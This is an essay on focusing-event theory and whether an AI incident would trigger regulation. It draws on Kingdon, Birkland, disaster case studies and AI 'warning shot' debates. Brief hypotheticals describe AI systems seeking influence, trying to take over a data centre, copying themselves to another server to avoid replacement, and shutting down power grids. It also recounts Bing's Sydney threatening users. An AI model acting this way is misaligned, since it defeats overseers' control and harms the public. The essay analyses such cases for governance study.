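# Focusing events and what kind of AI incident would trigger regulation

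## What a focusing event is

A focusing event is a sudden, relatively rare and harmful event that brings a problem to the attention of the public and policymakers almost simultaneously. Earthquakes, oil spills, plane crashes and terrorist attacks are the usual examples. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a book about why some problems get the US federal government's attention while others wait for years. Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, narrowed its meaning in 1997 so that researchers could count and compare such events. Writers on AI governance have borrowed the idea, mostly to ask whether an accident involving an AI system would lead to regulation. They also use their own term, "warning shot", whose meaning partly overlaps with Birkland's.

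### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon interviewed people in American health care and transport policy. Their accounts did not fit the textbook sequence, in which officials notice a problem, civil servants draw up options and a politician picks the best one, so he proposed that problems, policy proposals and politics run as three separate streams, each at its own pace, and that policy changes when someone manages to join them. Researchers call this the multiple streams framework. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that the framework separates problems from proposals because attention moves much faster than the drafting of solutions. By the time anyone has designed a law from scratch, officials have often turned to something else, so a workable proposal usually has to exist before the problem becomes urgent.

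The problem stream holds everything that competes for officials' attention. Officials attend seriously to only a small part of it, which political scientists call the agenda. Some problems reach the agenda through indicators, which are statistics such as the unemployment rate or the number of road deaths. Others reach it through feedback, which is what officials learn from running and evaluating existing programmes. Often neither is enough and the problem needs "a little push", a phrase of Kingdon's that DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote in *During Disaster*. A focusing event can provide that push. In the case of AI, a rising quarterly count of frauds committed with cloned voices would be an indicator, and an audit that found nobody enforcing an existing rule on such fraud would be feedback. The failure of a single automated system that killed forty people in one afternoon could be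 a focusing event.

In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, civil servants and interest-group analysts circulate and amend proposals. Kingdon called this the "policy primeval soup". Most ideas need a long period of what he called softening before specialists will accept them. The ideas that survive look technically workable and affordable, do not offend specialists' values, and have some chance of winning support from voters and elected officials. The politics stream consists of the balance of parties, the positions of organised interests, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

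A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics are present at once. A focusing event can open one, as can a sharp movement in an indicator or a change of government. Cairney and Zahariadis caution that most windows close before anyone has used them.

Policy entrepreneurs bring the streams together. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe them in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as people who put considerable time, energy and resources into changing the agenda. An entrepreneur may be an elected politician, an official, a campaigner or a determined citizen. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024) write in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* that, to succeed, an entrepreneur needs a persuasive story about the problem, a moment when policymakers will listen, and a solution that was available before the entrepreneur began drawing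 attention to the problem. Kingdon's entrepreneurs have their solution first and then wait for a problem to attach it to.

For example, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, calls it a paradigm of entrepreneurial policymaking, because many and perhaps most of its provisions had been on the wish list of the American right for years. The commission that investigated how the attacks had happened did not start until more than a year after them. For opponents of change, the best move in this period is often delay, because the longer the debate runs, the more it shifts from alarm about the event to the drawbacks of acting.

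### From Kingdon's definition to Birkland's

Kingdon defined focusing events broadly to include a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. People already sensed that medicine was growing expensive, and the scanner became a concrete example without any particular incident.

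Kingdon also doubted that events do much alone. A disaster needs what he called an accompaniment, such as a worry people already had in the back of their minds or a second disaster soon after. People can dismiss one disaster as a fluke, but a second soon after makes it look like a trend. An airliner crashed in a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978, and a DC-10 crashed in Chicago months later, in 1979. Every mention of aviation accidents in his interviews with transport specialists came in 1979.

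A definition that covers scanners, plane crashes and a senator's illness is hard to test against data. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) wanted to compare the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, so he needed criteria that he could apply to each in the same way. He kept the disasters and left out the other two categories, symbols and personal experiences, because, as he later explained, they do not occur at a definable time and place. His definition has five conditions. The event is sudden and relatively rare. People can reasonably describe it as harmful, or as revealing the possibility of greater future harm. Its actual or potential harms fall on a definable geographical area or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

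Suddenness separates focusing events from trends. A sudden event produces what the economist Anthony Downs called "alarmed discovery", whereas a problem that builds slowly gives every side time to argue about whether it is a problem. Suddenness also affects blame, because officials can attribute a disaster to chance if nobody could have foreseen it. DeLeo and Taylor's group used COVID-19 to test the limits of this condition. The pandemic dominated Congress's agenda, but experts had long expected one, it unfolded over months, and it was far from confined to one place. They conclude that it does not meet the classic definition, but concede that the boundary is blurred, since swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 escalated so quickly that the case counts acted much like a shock. A problem can therefore dominate politics without a focusing event, which matters for AI harms that accumulate, such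 as fraud or lost jobs.

Focusing events are rare by definition, which excludes routine harm. Car crashes kill far more Americans than plane crashes do, but they happen so often that people treat them as statistics. Rare events also have more force because specialists learn more from them. In a field where accidents are common, specialists already know most of what they could learn from the next one.

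An accident that hurt nobody can still meet the condition about harm, provided that participants can make a plausible case that it exposed a worse danger. Birkland studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a case, although it did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. Near misses therefore qualify in principle, but they lack the victims and pictures that reliably attract news coverage.

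Concentration explains the rest of the contrast between cars and planes, since two hundred deaths in one field draw more attention than two hundred deaths on two hundred roads. The setting that a definable place provides can also matter as much as the damage. Birkland argues that the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 shocked people partly because the oil fouled the Alaskan wilderness rather than an industrial harbour that had seen spills before. "Community of interest" extends the condition to victims connected by something other than geography. This half of the phrase may be more important for AI, because a fault in a widely used model could injure people on four continents who have only the product in common. Whether they would be seen as a community is an open question.

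Simultaneous knowledge is the most politically important condition. Insiders normally see indicators first, because an agency or trade association collects the figures and publishes them with its own interpretation. When a tanker runs aground on live television, the industry and its regulators find out when everybody else does, so they can't first agree among themselves on what kind of event it was. Groups previously shut out of the discussion can offer an explanation as early as anyone.

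Other schools of policy research consider a wider range of events. The advocacy coalition framework, which explains policy through long-lived alliances of like-minded groups, counts recessions and shifts in public opinion among its "external shocks". Researchers of punctuated equilibrium, who study why long periods of stability give way to bursts of change, include important court rulings. None of these is a focusing event under Birkland's definition. The launch of a startling new AI model isn't one either, even if it alarms many ministers, unless it comes with some harm or visible danger.

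### Why "potential"

Birkland defined a *potential* focusing event. An observer can check all five conditions within days, but Birkland calls his theory retrodictive because researchers can judge how much an event focused attention only by watching what followed. In his own work he looked at the two years after an event, although he notes that some effects appear and fade much faster and others take far longer.

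The qualifier "potential" keeps the theory from being circular. If a focusing event were defined as an event that drew a great deal of attention, the claim that focusing events draw attention would be true by definition. Birkland fixed the features first and then measured the response, often by using congressional hearings. This let him ask which features go with a large response and find events that met every condition but drew little response. The distinction also limits what anyone can say about AI incidents in advance. A forecaster can say that a given accident would be a potential focusing event, but whether it would become an actual one depends on what else is in the news that month, who has a proposal ready and which early explanations people accept.

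### Attention, agenda and policy

Researchers separately measure three possible outcomes of a focusing event: attention, a place on the agenda and policy change. People who say an event "changed everything" usually conflate them. Attention is the easiest to get, and most disasters produce some. An event reaches the agenda only when officials begin exploring what government might do about the failure it exposed. Policy change means that a law, a rule or an institution is different afterwards. In their pandemic study, DeLeo and Taylor's group counted *New York Times* stories to track media attention and entries in the *Congressional Record*, the transcript of proceedings in Congress, to track the agenda. They examined policy change through a case study, because counting mentions cannot show whether policy changed.

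School shootings in the United States draw intense coverage and reach Congress, but they don't necessarily lead to broad policy change. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress eventually enacted a narrow set of measures, chiefly harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security. On highly contested issues, extra attention can even make policy change harder, since every camp floods the debate with its own account of the cause to crowd out the others. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed the rules on preventing and cleaning up spills.

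Even a new statute is weaker evidence than it seems, because in many laws passed after disasters, legislators give existing programmes more money without checking whether those programmes had worked.

### Warning shots

Writers on AI safety separately developed a similar idea, which they call a "warning shot". An early use of the term is in *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He imagines AI systems that have learned to seek influence and occasionally fail badly, as when an automated corporation runs off with its investors' money. He thinks people would broadly understand the danger but struggle to say how large it was, and prevention might be expensive, so society may not respond until there is "a clear warning shot". He adds that if developers are good at catching small failures early, there may be no medium-sized ones to learn from.

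Christiano uses the phrase in passing, without defining it. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry on a reference site for newcomers, credits him with its first use in the AI safety literature. That may be right, though it is hard to prove who first used an ordinary English expression. A year later, Daniel Kokotajlo asked on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, which warning-shot scenarios were most plausible, so the term was in some use by 2020.

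The term "warning shot" has no settled meaning. *Warning shot*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, defines it as a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by making people more worried about the next catastrophe. The entry uses "warning sign" for anything milder, which can include a persuasive book, and "fire alarm" for a sign that makes the danger common knowledge, but notes that people sometimes use "warning shot" and "fire alarm" as synonyms for "warning sign". AISafety.info describes a narrow usage that requires something like mass death and a broad one that covers any AI-caused event that raises concern. Its example is an AI system that tries to take over a data centre and is stopped before it does significant harm. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a more recent EA Forum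 post, uses the term for a public display of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) on a scale that does not threaten humanity's survival.

For questions about regulation, the broad sense of "warning shot" is the useful one. It means an event short of global catastrophe that makes extreme future risks from AI credible to policymakers or the public. Birkland's definition of a focusing event depends on what happened, how suddenly, to whom, and who found out when, whereas whether an event is a warning shot depends on what it reveals about later, larger dangers and whether it changes anyone's mind.

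Three Mile Island can count as both a focusing event and a warning shot, and AISafety.info cites it as a notable warning shot about nuclear power. Many incidents will not be both. If a laboratory found in testing that its model copies itself to another server when it learns that engineers plan to replace it, specialists might well treat that as a warning shot. But it would have harmed nobody and affected no particular community, and it would fail the condition of simultaneous knowledge because the public would learn of it weeks after the developer did, from the developer's own report. A fault in hospital software that killed thirty patients in one city over a weekend would meet all of Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event, and it might produce a strict law on medical software without changing opinion about extreme AI risk.

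## How disasters change policy, and why many do not

Before a disaster leads to a new law, journalists usually cover it, groups that want change mobilise, legislators hold hearings, and someone drafts a bill that can pass. Defenders of the existing policy can interrupt this process at any step. They seldom need to win the argument outright, because public attention fades on its own.

### From the event to the hearing room

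Coverage depends on more than the size of the disaster. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm* describes research by the political scientist Amber Boydstun and her colleagues, who define a media storm as a sudden burst of heavy coverage lasting at least a week. They compared pairs of similar events, only one of which had set off a storm. A storm needed a dramatic event, a political background that made the story easy to interpret (such as similar stories in recent news), and room on the news agenda. Presumably, a serious accident can go almost unnoticed if it happens during election week.

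Pictures also affect how much influence a disaster has. In 1989 viewers all over the United States saw birds and sea mammals covered in oil from the *Exxon Valdez*. Birkland wonders whether the spill would have had the same influence twenty years earlier, when broadcasters could not send such images across the country so quickly.

Heavy media coverage of a disaster is mostly critical, and it weakens the small circle of officials, legislators and industry representatives who normally run a specialised policy. Sometimes groups outside the circle then demand to be heard, as environmental organisations do after oil spills. In other cases, insiders with expertise or legal authority react to the alarm by promoting their own plans. Petridou and colleagues put the laws that followed September 11 in this category because the public wanted action but a few well-placed people decided what it would be.

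Issue containment means trying to keep an event from growing into a demand for change. After *Exxon Valdez*, oil companies did this largely by staying away from Congress. Birkland found that their representatives appeared there less often than before the spill, and when they did appear, they discussed oil spills in general and avoided linking the problem to that ship. Environmental groups appeared much more often and named particular spills. After school shootings, the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights lobby, and its allies use a different method. They say that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy for political gain and that legislators should not act in haste. Both methods delay action. Birkland hypothesizes that the range of proposals is widest just after an event and then shrinks, as people notice that some ideas are unconstitutional and others have no chance of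 a majority. If so, groups that want change should propose as many ideas as they can early on.

### What congressional testimony shows

Hearings are the easiest stage of this contest to study, because Congress publishes transcripts that identify each witness. Birkland used these transcripts in a 1998 article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*. He scored each witness +1 for supporting existing policy, −1 for criticising it and 0 for taking neither side. His data covered 568 witnesses on earthquakes, 592 on hurricanes, 1,219 on oil spills and 1,390 on nuclear accidents. He also separated testimony about a specific event from testimony about the subject in general.

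Testimony on oil spills differed sharply from testimony on nuclear power. On oil spills, 39% of testimony was tied to a specific event, which works out to about 475 witnesses, compared with 17% on nuclear power, or about 240 witnesses. The mean score for testimony equals the share of supporters minus the share of critics. On oil spills, it was −0.46 when the testimony concerned a particular spill and −0.06, close to an even balance, when it did not. A mean of −0.46 could come from 60% critics, 14% supporters and 26% neutral witnesses. On nuclear power, the mean was nearly the same whether or not the testimony concerned a particular accident.

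Some of the gap in scores probably reflects who chose to mention an oil spill, since environmental groups named spills and the industry avoided doing so. The scores are better evidence of how the two sides used spills in argument than of spills turning witnesses against existing policy.

There are other reasons for caution. Congressional committees choose most of their witnesses, so the tone of a hearing partly reflects what the chair wanted on the record. A mean near zero can describe a panel of neutral experts or one split evenly between hostile sides. Even angry testimony may not lead to a law. Birkland has since acknowledged that he measured how much Congress discussed a problem without studying what was said. He also concedes that researchers who concentrate on disaster-prone fields may be selecting cases in which events are likely to matter.

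### *Exxon Valdez* and Three Mile Island

Nobody could plausibly deny the harm the *Exxon Valdez* had done, and an organised environmental coalition was ready to explain it. Most of the work of designing a law had also been done before the spill. Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years, largely over liability and in particular over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, so members already knew the main proposals and the objections to them. The spill broke the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 let states keep their stricter rules and required double hulls on new tankers.

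The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, gave television crews little to film except the cooling towers. Opponents of nuclear power called the accident a narrow escape, while the industry called it a success, saying the plant's layers of backup systems had worked. Nuclear companies were therefore much more willing to discuss Three Mile Island before Congress than oil companies were to discuss the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The two sides had been entrenched for years, and because the harm was invisible and disputed, neither had a reason to change its position.

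Birkland doubts the common belief that the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed the American nuclear industry. He relies on the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the closed group of officials and legislators who had promoted nuclear power had already lost control by 1974, and that the prospects for new civilian plants were by then very poor. Congress had also replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted the technology, with a Nuclear Regulatory Commission meant chiefly to regulate it. Three Mile Island did lead to changes in operator training and emergency planning, but it could not have caused the larger political shift, which came five years earlier.

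Birkland generalized from cases like this in 1998, arguing that defenders of current policy can more easily contain failures of high technology, such as computer network shutdowns, as long as the harm stays invisible and ambiguous. The operator of a failed network usually knows more about the failure than anyone else, and outsiders have no visible damage, such as oiled birds, to point to.

### Earthquakes and hurricanes

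Visible harm does not guarantee reform either. Hurricanes damage American towns far more often than earthquakes do, yet the federal government set up a programme to reduce the danger from earthquakes before it had one for hurricanes. After the Alaska earthquake of 1964 and the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, seismologists and engineers pressed for research and safer construction, and Congress created the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program in 1977.

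Birkland attributes the difference to the earthquake specialists, a small professional community that agreed on what government should do and used each new earthquake as another chance to ask for it. No comparable group argued in Congress for buildings that could better withstand hurricanes. Much of the pressure after hurricanes came from places that needed money to rebuild, so the federal government mostly provided relief. Congress did not create a similar programme for windstorms until 2004.

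### When an event widens the argument

In his early theory, Birkland assumed that an event brings new information, clarifies the causes of a problem and so narrows the choice of remedies. In 2019 he called this account "mechanistic" and at best incomplete. More attention does not necessarily reduce ambiguity. He adds that clarity could make policy change harder, because compromise needs some vagueness, and defenders of the status quo may resist more strongly once they see what is at stake.

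September 11 is his main example. The hijackers had carried weapons through airport checkpoints and forced their way into cockpits, and Congress addressed both screening and cockpit doors. The attacks also revived proposals on less directly related matters, such as bomb detection and airport employees, and aviation specialists already knew nearly all of them. The airlines, the government and the airports had argued for years over better screening and who should pay for it. In November 2001 Congress made screening a federal job.

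The Patriot Act had become law even earlier, on October 26, about six weeks after the attacks. Petridou and colleagues identify Attorney General John Ashcroft as its chief policy entrepreneur. He and his supporters denied that the law was a mere wish list. They said members of Congress had introduced its ideas before and seen them stall, but that is close to describing a wish list. The law later proved more useful for prosecuting drug offences and other ordinary crimes than for detecting terrorism.

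The reorganisation of government after September 11 followed a similar pattern. A commission had called for a homeland security agency before the attacks, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002. The FBI and CIA, the agencies most implicated in failing to stop the plot, had enough political support to stay out of the new department. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disaster relief, lacked that support and was moved into it. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that emergency services had performed reasonably well on September 11 and that little about the attacks called for moving FEMA. Its work on natural hazards had already been declining, and the new emphasis on terrorism weakened it further. Hurricane Katrina exposed this weakness in 2005, although Birkland allows that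 a storm of that size might have overwhelmed any version of the agency.

How a disaster changes policy also depends on what a legislature is able to pass. Congress responded narrowly to Columbine partly because it cannot easily restrict the content of entertainment, it does not run the schools, and the NRA's influence made gun control hard to pass.

State legislatures have more freedom, and their response to mass shootings has depended on which party is in control. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) compared states that had suffered a mass shooting with states that had not. Poliquin describes the data as more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws from 1990 to 2014. Legislatures considered 15% more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions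 doubled. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws tightening restrictions, or on enacted laws of any kind where Democrats were in control.

### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful test because it separates attention from the other features of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues compared it with earlier outbreaks over 103 quarters, beginning in 1995. They report that an increase of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70% more entries in the *Congressional Record* and over 300% more *New York Times* stories. The coefficients in this kind of model are on a logarithmic scale, so the real increases were probably larger. The increases for SARS, Ebola and swine flu were far smaller. The estimates rest on only nine months of the pandemic, but there is little doubt that it drew much more attention than the earlier outbreaks.

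COVID-19 differed from a classic focusing event in that it unfolded slowly and worldwide, and officials noticed it before the public did. The legislative response also differed. Between March and August 2020 Congress enacted eleven laws, including the CARES Act, which authorised about $2 trillion. They paid for testing, treatment and economic support, and some adjusted programmes that were working badly, but none aimed to prevent the next pandemic. Avian influenza infected very few people in the 2000s and never became a pandemic, but it gave officials years of warning, which they used to revise emergency organisation and the liability rules for vaccines. A slow threat can therefore produce more preparation than the first months of an overwhelming crisis, when legislators are occupied with relief.

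### One disaster or several

Later research gives some support to Kingdon's point that a second disaster makes the first look less like a fluke. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by Kristin O'Donovan which found that single events tend not to open policy windows, while accumulated experience does. Several of the famous cases involved more than one event. In June 1989, while Congress was working on oil-spill legislation, three more spills occurred within about two days, off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston. Letters containing anthrax followed September 11 within weeks. Congress passed a federal gun law in June 2022, a month after mass shootings ten days apart in Buffalo and Uvalde.

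Oregon State University's *Natural disasters must be deadly to prompt local climate policy change* describes two combinations of circumstances that preceded new local policies after extreme weather. Both included a high death toll, along with focused media coverage in Democratic-leaning communities and past experience of other unusual weather in Republican-leaning ones. The resulting changes were modest, such as levees, firebreaks and tornado shelters.

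Repetition can also wear attention down. Birkland suggested in 2019 that events may stop focusing attention once they become frequent. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) examined Google searches over a one-year period for eighteen hurricanes, six before the pandemic, six during it and six after. Public interest fell significantly during COVID-19 and did not recover. The study attributes this to a flood of information and misinformation and to political polarisation. This is plausible, but six storms per period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in whom they hit. Search data also measure public curiosity, and a legislature may act on a problem few people look up. Both findings can be true if a short series of shocks builds pressure and a long one dulls attention, but nobody has established where the change occurs.

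Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and much of it from Congress, where committees hold public hearings and a determined minority can block a bill. Research elsewhere gives less reason to expect reform. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared the number and severity of natural disasters in 85 countries in 2007–2011 with each government's subsequent progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. Countries that had more disasters, or more severe ones, did not make more progress, and the weak relationship the study found was slightly negative. Chile and Japan both suffered far more deaths from natural hazards than their long-run averages, but Chile reported a large improvement and Japan almost none. An obvious weakness of the study is that governments scored their own progress. Averages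 across many countries can also hide a rare event that greatly changes policy in one of them.

Economic damage may explain part of the negative relationship. *Defocusing Disasters* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) presents a theoretical model of climate policy in which a disaster makes the risk more salient but also destroys output and requires spending on reconstruction. The economic damage can outweigh the greater salience, so that a government does less about climate change just as the public becomes more worried about it. A disaster that left public budgets intact would not hold back policy in this way.

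*Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) covers the longest period, reviewing Swiss flood regulation from 1848 to 2020 to identify the floods that led to a fundamental change of approach. A flood had this effect only if it was large and struck when an influential coalition already favoured change. Media coverage and parliamentary attention after the flood mattered less, which is a problem for a field that has often used attention to measure an event's power.

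## What AI governance writers say an incident would need

AI governance writers used Kingdon's framework before they used Birkland's. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, complained that people working on AI risk had produced many proposals but had hardly studied how governments adopt them. They examined what each of Kingdon's streams implied for AI. Their most useful question was how many policy windows the field would get, which matters because some problems, such as an arms race, may be solvable only by governments.

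They also wrote that an issue needs a focusing event before the public will discuss it. This goes further than Kingdon, who thought indicators or feedback could sometimes be enough. Their AI example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The match drew heavy coverage but harmed nobody, so it does not meet Birkland's definition.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, cites Birkland's 1998 article on how focusing events affect politics. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites his book *After Disaster* beside the remark that many researchers expect harmful incidents or near misses to be necessary before strict AI rules become politically possible. The book supports the general idea that such events can make new rules politically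 possible, but not a forecast about AI.

### Why a concrete event might be necessary

Political scientists call groups with more than a passing interest in an issue "publics". Perry and Uuk think few publics will form around AI risk, because the problem seems remote, abstract and uncertain. A legislator who acts early has to justify real costs to voters who have not yet seen anything go wrong. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that after an incident, advocates can ask governments to respond to a demonstrated failure instead of a possible future one.

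*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an EA Forum post, offers a personal analogy. The writer knew an unhealthy habit was risky but ignored it until a routine blood test showed high fat levels. The result made the risk feel real, and the writer changed almost at once.

Wilkinson and colleagues make a similar argument about international rules. The United States does not want to bind its AI industry by treaty, China will not give outside inspectors access to its models, and most other countries care more about getting the technology than about restraining it. They think only a crisis is likely to make inaction worse for governments than cooperation.

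Regulation does not always require an incident, however. Governments agreed to the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty during the Cold War, before any major disaster in either place. AI may be a harder case because companies and governments already expect to profit from it.

### Three lists of conditions

Comparing disasters that led to international agreements with disasters that did not suggests five conditions for an agreement:

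- An institution already exists that has technical expertise and enough standing to bring governments together.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments have political reasons to cooperate.
- A workable remedy is ready.

Wilkinson and colleagues name four characteristics an incident would need: nobody can plausibly deny what the problem is; the harm falls equally on all the major powers; it occurs in a sector whose experts people already trust, such as finance or cybersecurity; and that sector has its own coordination mechanisms. They want the harm to be equal because they worry that a country that suffers less will blame the others or look for an advantage. A ready remedy is not one of the four, but much of their report is about preparing one.

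*Warning shots for AI existential risk* is a 2026 post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. It sets a higher bar because it aims to halt the development of superintelligence (AI more capable than all humans). It has eight criteria. The event must be likely to happen, and early enough to leave time for a response. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, rightly or wrongly. It must turn them against further AI development, and a policy response must be available.

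The condition about backlash is the most important addition. A pandemic started with AI's help would be terrible and sudden, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved. Governments might also respond by buying more AI to detect and treat the next outbreak. An event can therefore meet all five treaty conditions and produce an agreement that doesn't slow AI down.

### The historical cases

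A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on providing assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made this speed possible because it employed people who could draft treaties, both Cold War blocs trusted its experts, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

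The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale. As with Chernobyl, the IAEA already existed, but governments agreed only to a non-binding action plan. One likely reason is that far less of the harm crossed borders. Another is that the Chernobyl conventions had already filled the most obvious gap.

The ozone hole shows how much work can precede a sudden agreement. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals called CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for about ten years. The problem became urgent in 1985, when scientists discovered a hole over Antarctica, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By then the UN Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiation, and the chemical company DuPont, which expected to profit from substitutes, had come to support regulation.

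Wilkinson and colleagues treat the 2008 financial crisis as their best example. Banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time, officials understood how the failures spread, and central banks already had emergency powers. Governments then made the G20 their main economic forum, set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks, and raised banks' capital requirements under the Basel III agreement. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

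Their second case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked users' files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It forced British hospitals to cancel appointments and cost the National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little new international governance followed, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction.

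COVID-19 is their example of failure. It harmed every major power, and the World Health Organization existed to coordinate a response. But governments disputed the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and followed very different policies at home. The organisation's members adopted a binding Pandemic Agreement in 2025 after more than three years of negotiation, but the United States is not taking part and nobody has direct power to enforce it.

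The cases only partly fit the conditions. Chernobyl led to treaties faster than any of the others, but its fallout landed mainly on the Soviet Union and Europe, so it doesn't meet the condition of equal harm. Everyone could also blame one government, which Wilkinson and colleagues consider an obstacle to cooperation. The standard of success also varies between cases. Basel III counts as a success, although it is not a treaty and each country has to put it into its own law. COVID-19, the supposed failure, did eventually lead to a binding treaty.

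The cases are also too few to test so many conditions. Writers mostly chose famous disasters, several already common in debates about AI, and then derived the conditions from the outcomes they wanted to explain. A better test would take a large set of disasters, score each one on the conditions before looking at the outcome, and count how often the conditions predicted an agreement. Nohrstedt and colleagues came closer to this with natural hazards and found no sign that disasters generally bring reform.

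Most of these cases concern treaties, but a national legislature can act on harm inside its own borders without a rival's consent. The *Exxon Valdez* spill harmed one American state and still led to a strong federal law. National AI regulation probably doesn't require cross-border or equal harm, but a clear cause, political support and a ready proposal still matter.

### Two hypothetical events

The table compares two hypothetical events against Birkland's definition, the five treaty conditions, and the characteristics that Wilkinson and colleagues add. In the first event, an AI system shuts down the power grids of several countries for a week before engineers contain it. In the second, companies automate office work over five years and unemployment rises a little each quarter.

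| Condition | Week-long blackout | Gradual job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Birkland: sudden | Passes | Fails |
| Birkland: relatively rare | Passes | Fails, since layoffs are routine |
| Birkland: harmful | Passes | Passes |
| Birkland: concentrated on a place or community | Passes | Partly, in certain occupations |
| Birkland: public and policymakers learn together | Passes for the blackout, doubtful for its cause | Fails, since employers know first |
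| Treaty: existing institution | Partly, for energy and cybersecurity but not for AI | Partly, through labour ministries |
| Treaty: clear cause | Doubtful | Fails |
| Treaty: cross-border harm | Passes | Weak, since each country has its own losses |
| Treaty: political alignment | Doubtful | Fails, since employers gain |
| Treaty: available remedy | Partly, for grids more than for AI | Partly, through benefits and retraining |
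| Wilkinson and colleagues: undeniable framing | Passes as a grid failure, doubtful as an AI failure | Fails |
| Wilkinson and colleagues: equal harm to major powers | Fails unless all of them lose power | Doubtful |
| Wilkinson and colleagues: trusted experts | Passes | Doubtful, since economists disagree |
| Wilkinson and colleagues: existing coordination | Partly, among grid operators and cyber agencies | Weak |

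The blackout is clearly a potential focusing event. In two earlier attacks that *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares, disruption to daily life made more of an impression than technical sophistication, which suggests the blackout would also be hard to ignore. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security community remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's control systems, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol and the White House stepped in.

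The difficulty lies in the cause of the incident, which the grid operators and the AI developer would learn before anyone else. If the system had been working for a hostile state, the public would be angry mostly at that state. I would not be surprised by a strict new law on grid security that barely covered AI.

Gradual job loss fails most of the tests, although it could still reach the agenda through indicators such as the unemployment rate. Readers of *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a 2025 LessWrong post, discussed how job loss might become an event. One imagined a private equity firm that buys a household name, fires 90% of the staff and announces that AI will replace them. Another replied that businesses might close one by one while more automated rivals grew, and that "you can't photograph a quantity". The takeover would be sudden and have identifiable victims, but it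 would probably lead to a debate about layoffs, with little attention to catastrophic risk.

### Objections to relying on warning shots

Some critics think the concept is empty. The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation, so people who say they are waiting for one are waiting for whatever will convince them. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Many people found the threats funny because the chatbot obviously could not carry them out, and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch. Early failures tend to look similarly incompetent. People can also read a near miss as proof that the danger is small, as some do with the nuclear near misses of the Cold War.

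Birkland's definition avoids the circularity but does not solve the problem of persuasion. Governments and companies could decide in advance what they would treat as a warning. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Some might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. Such commitments would make an event harder to explain away, though Mengesha concedes that organisations might file plans they don't intend to follow.

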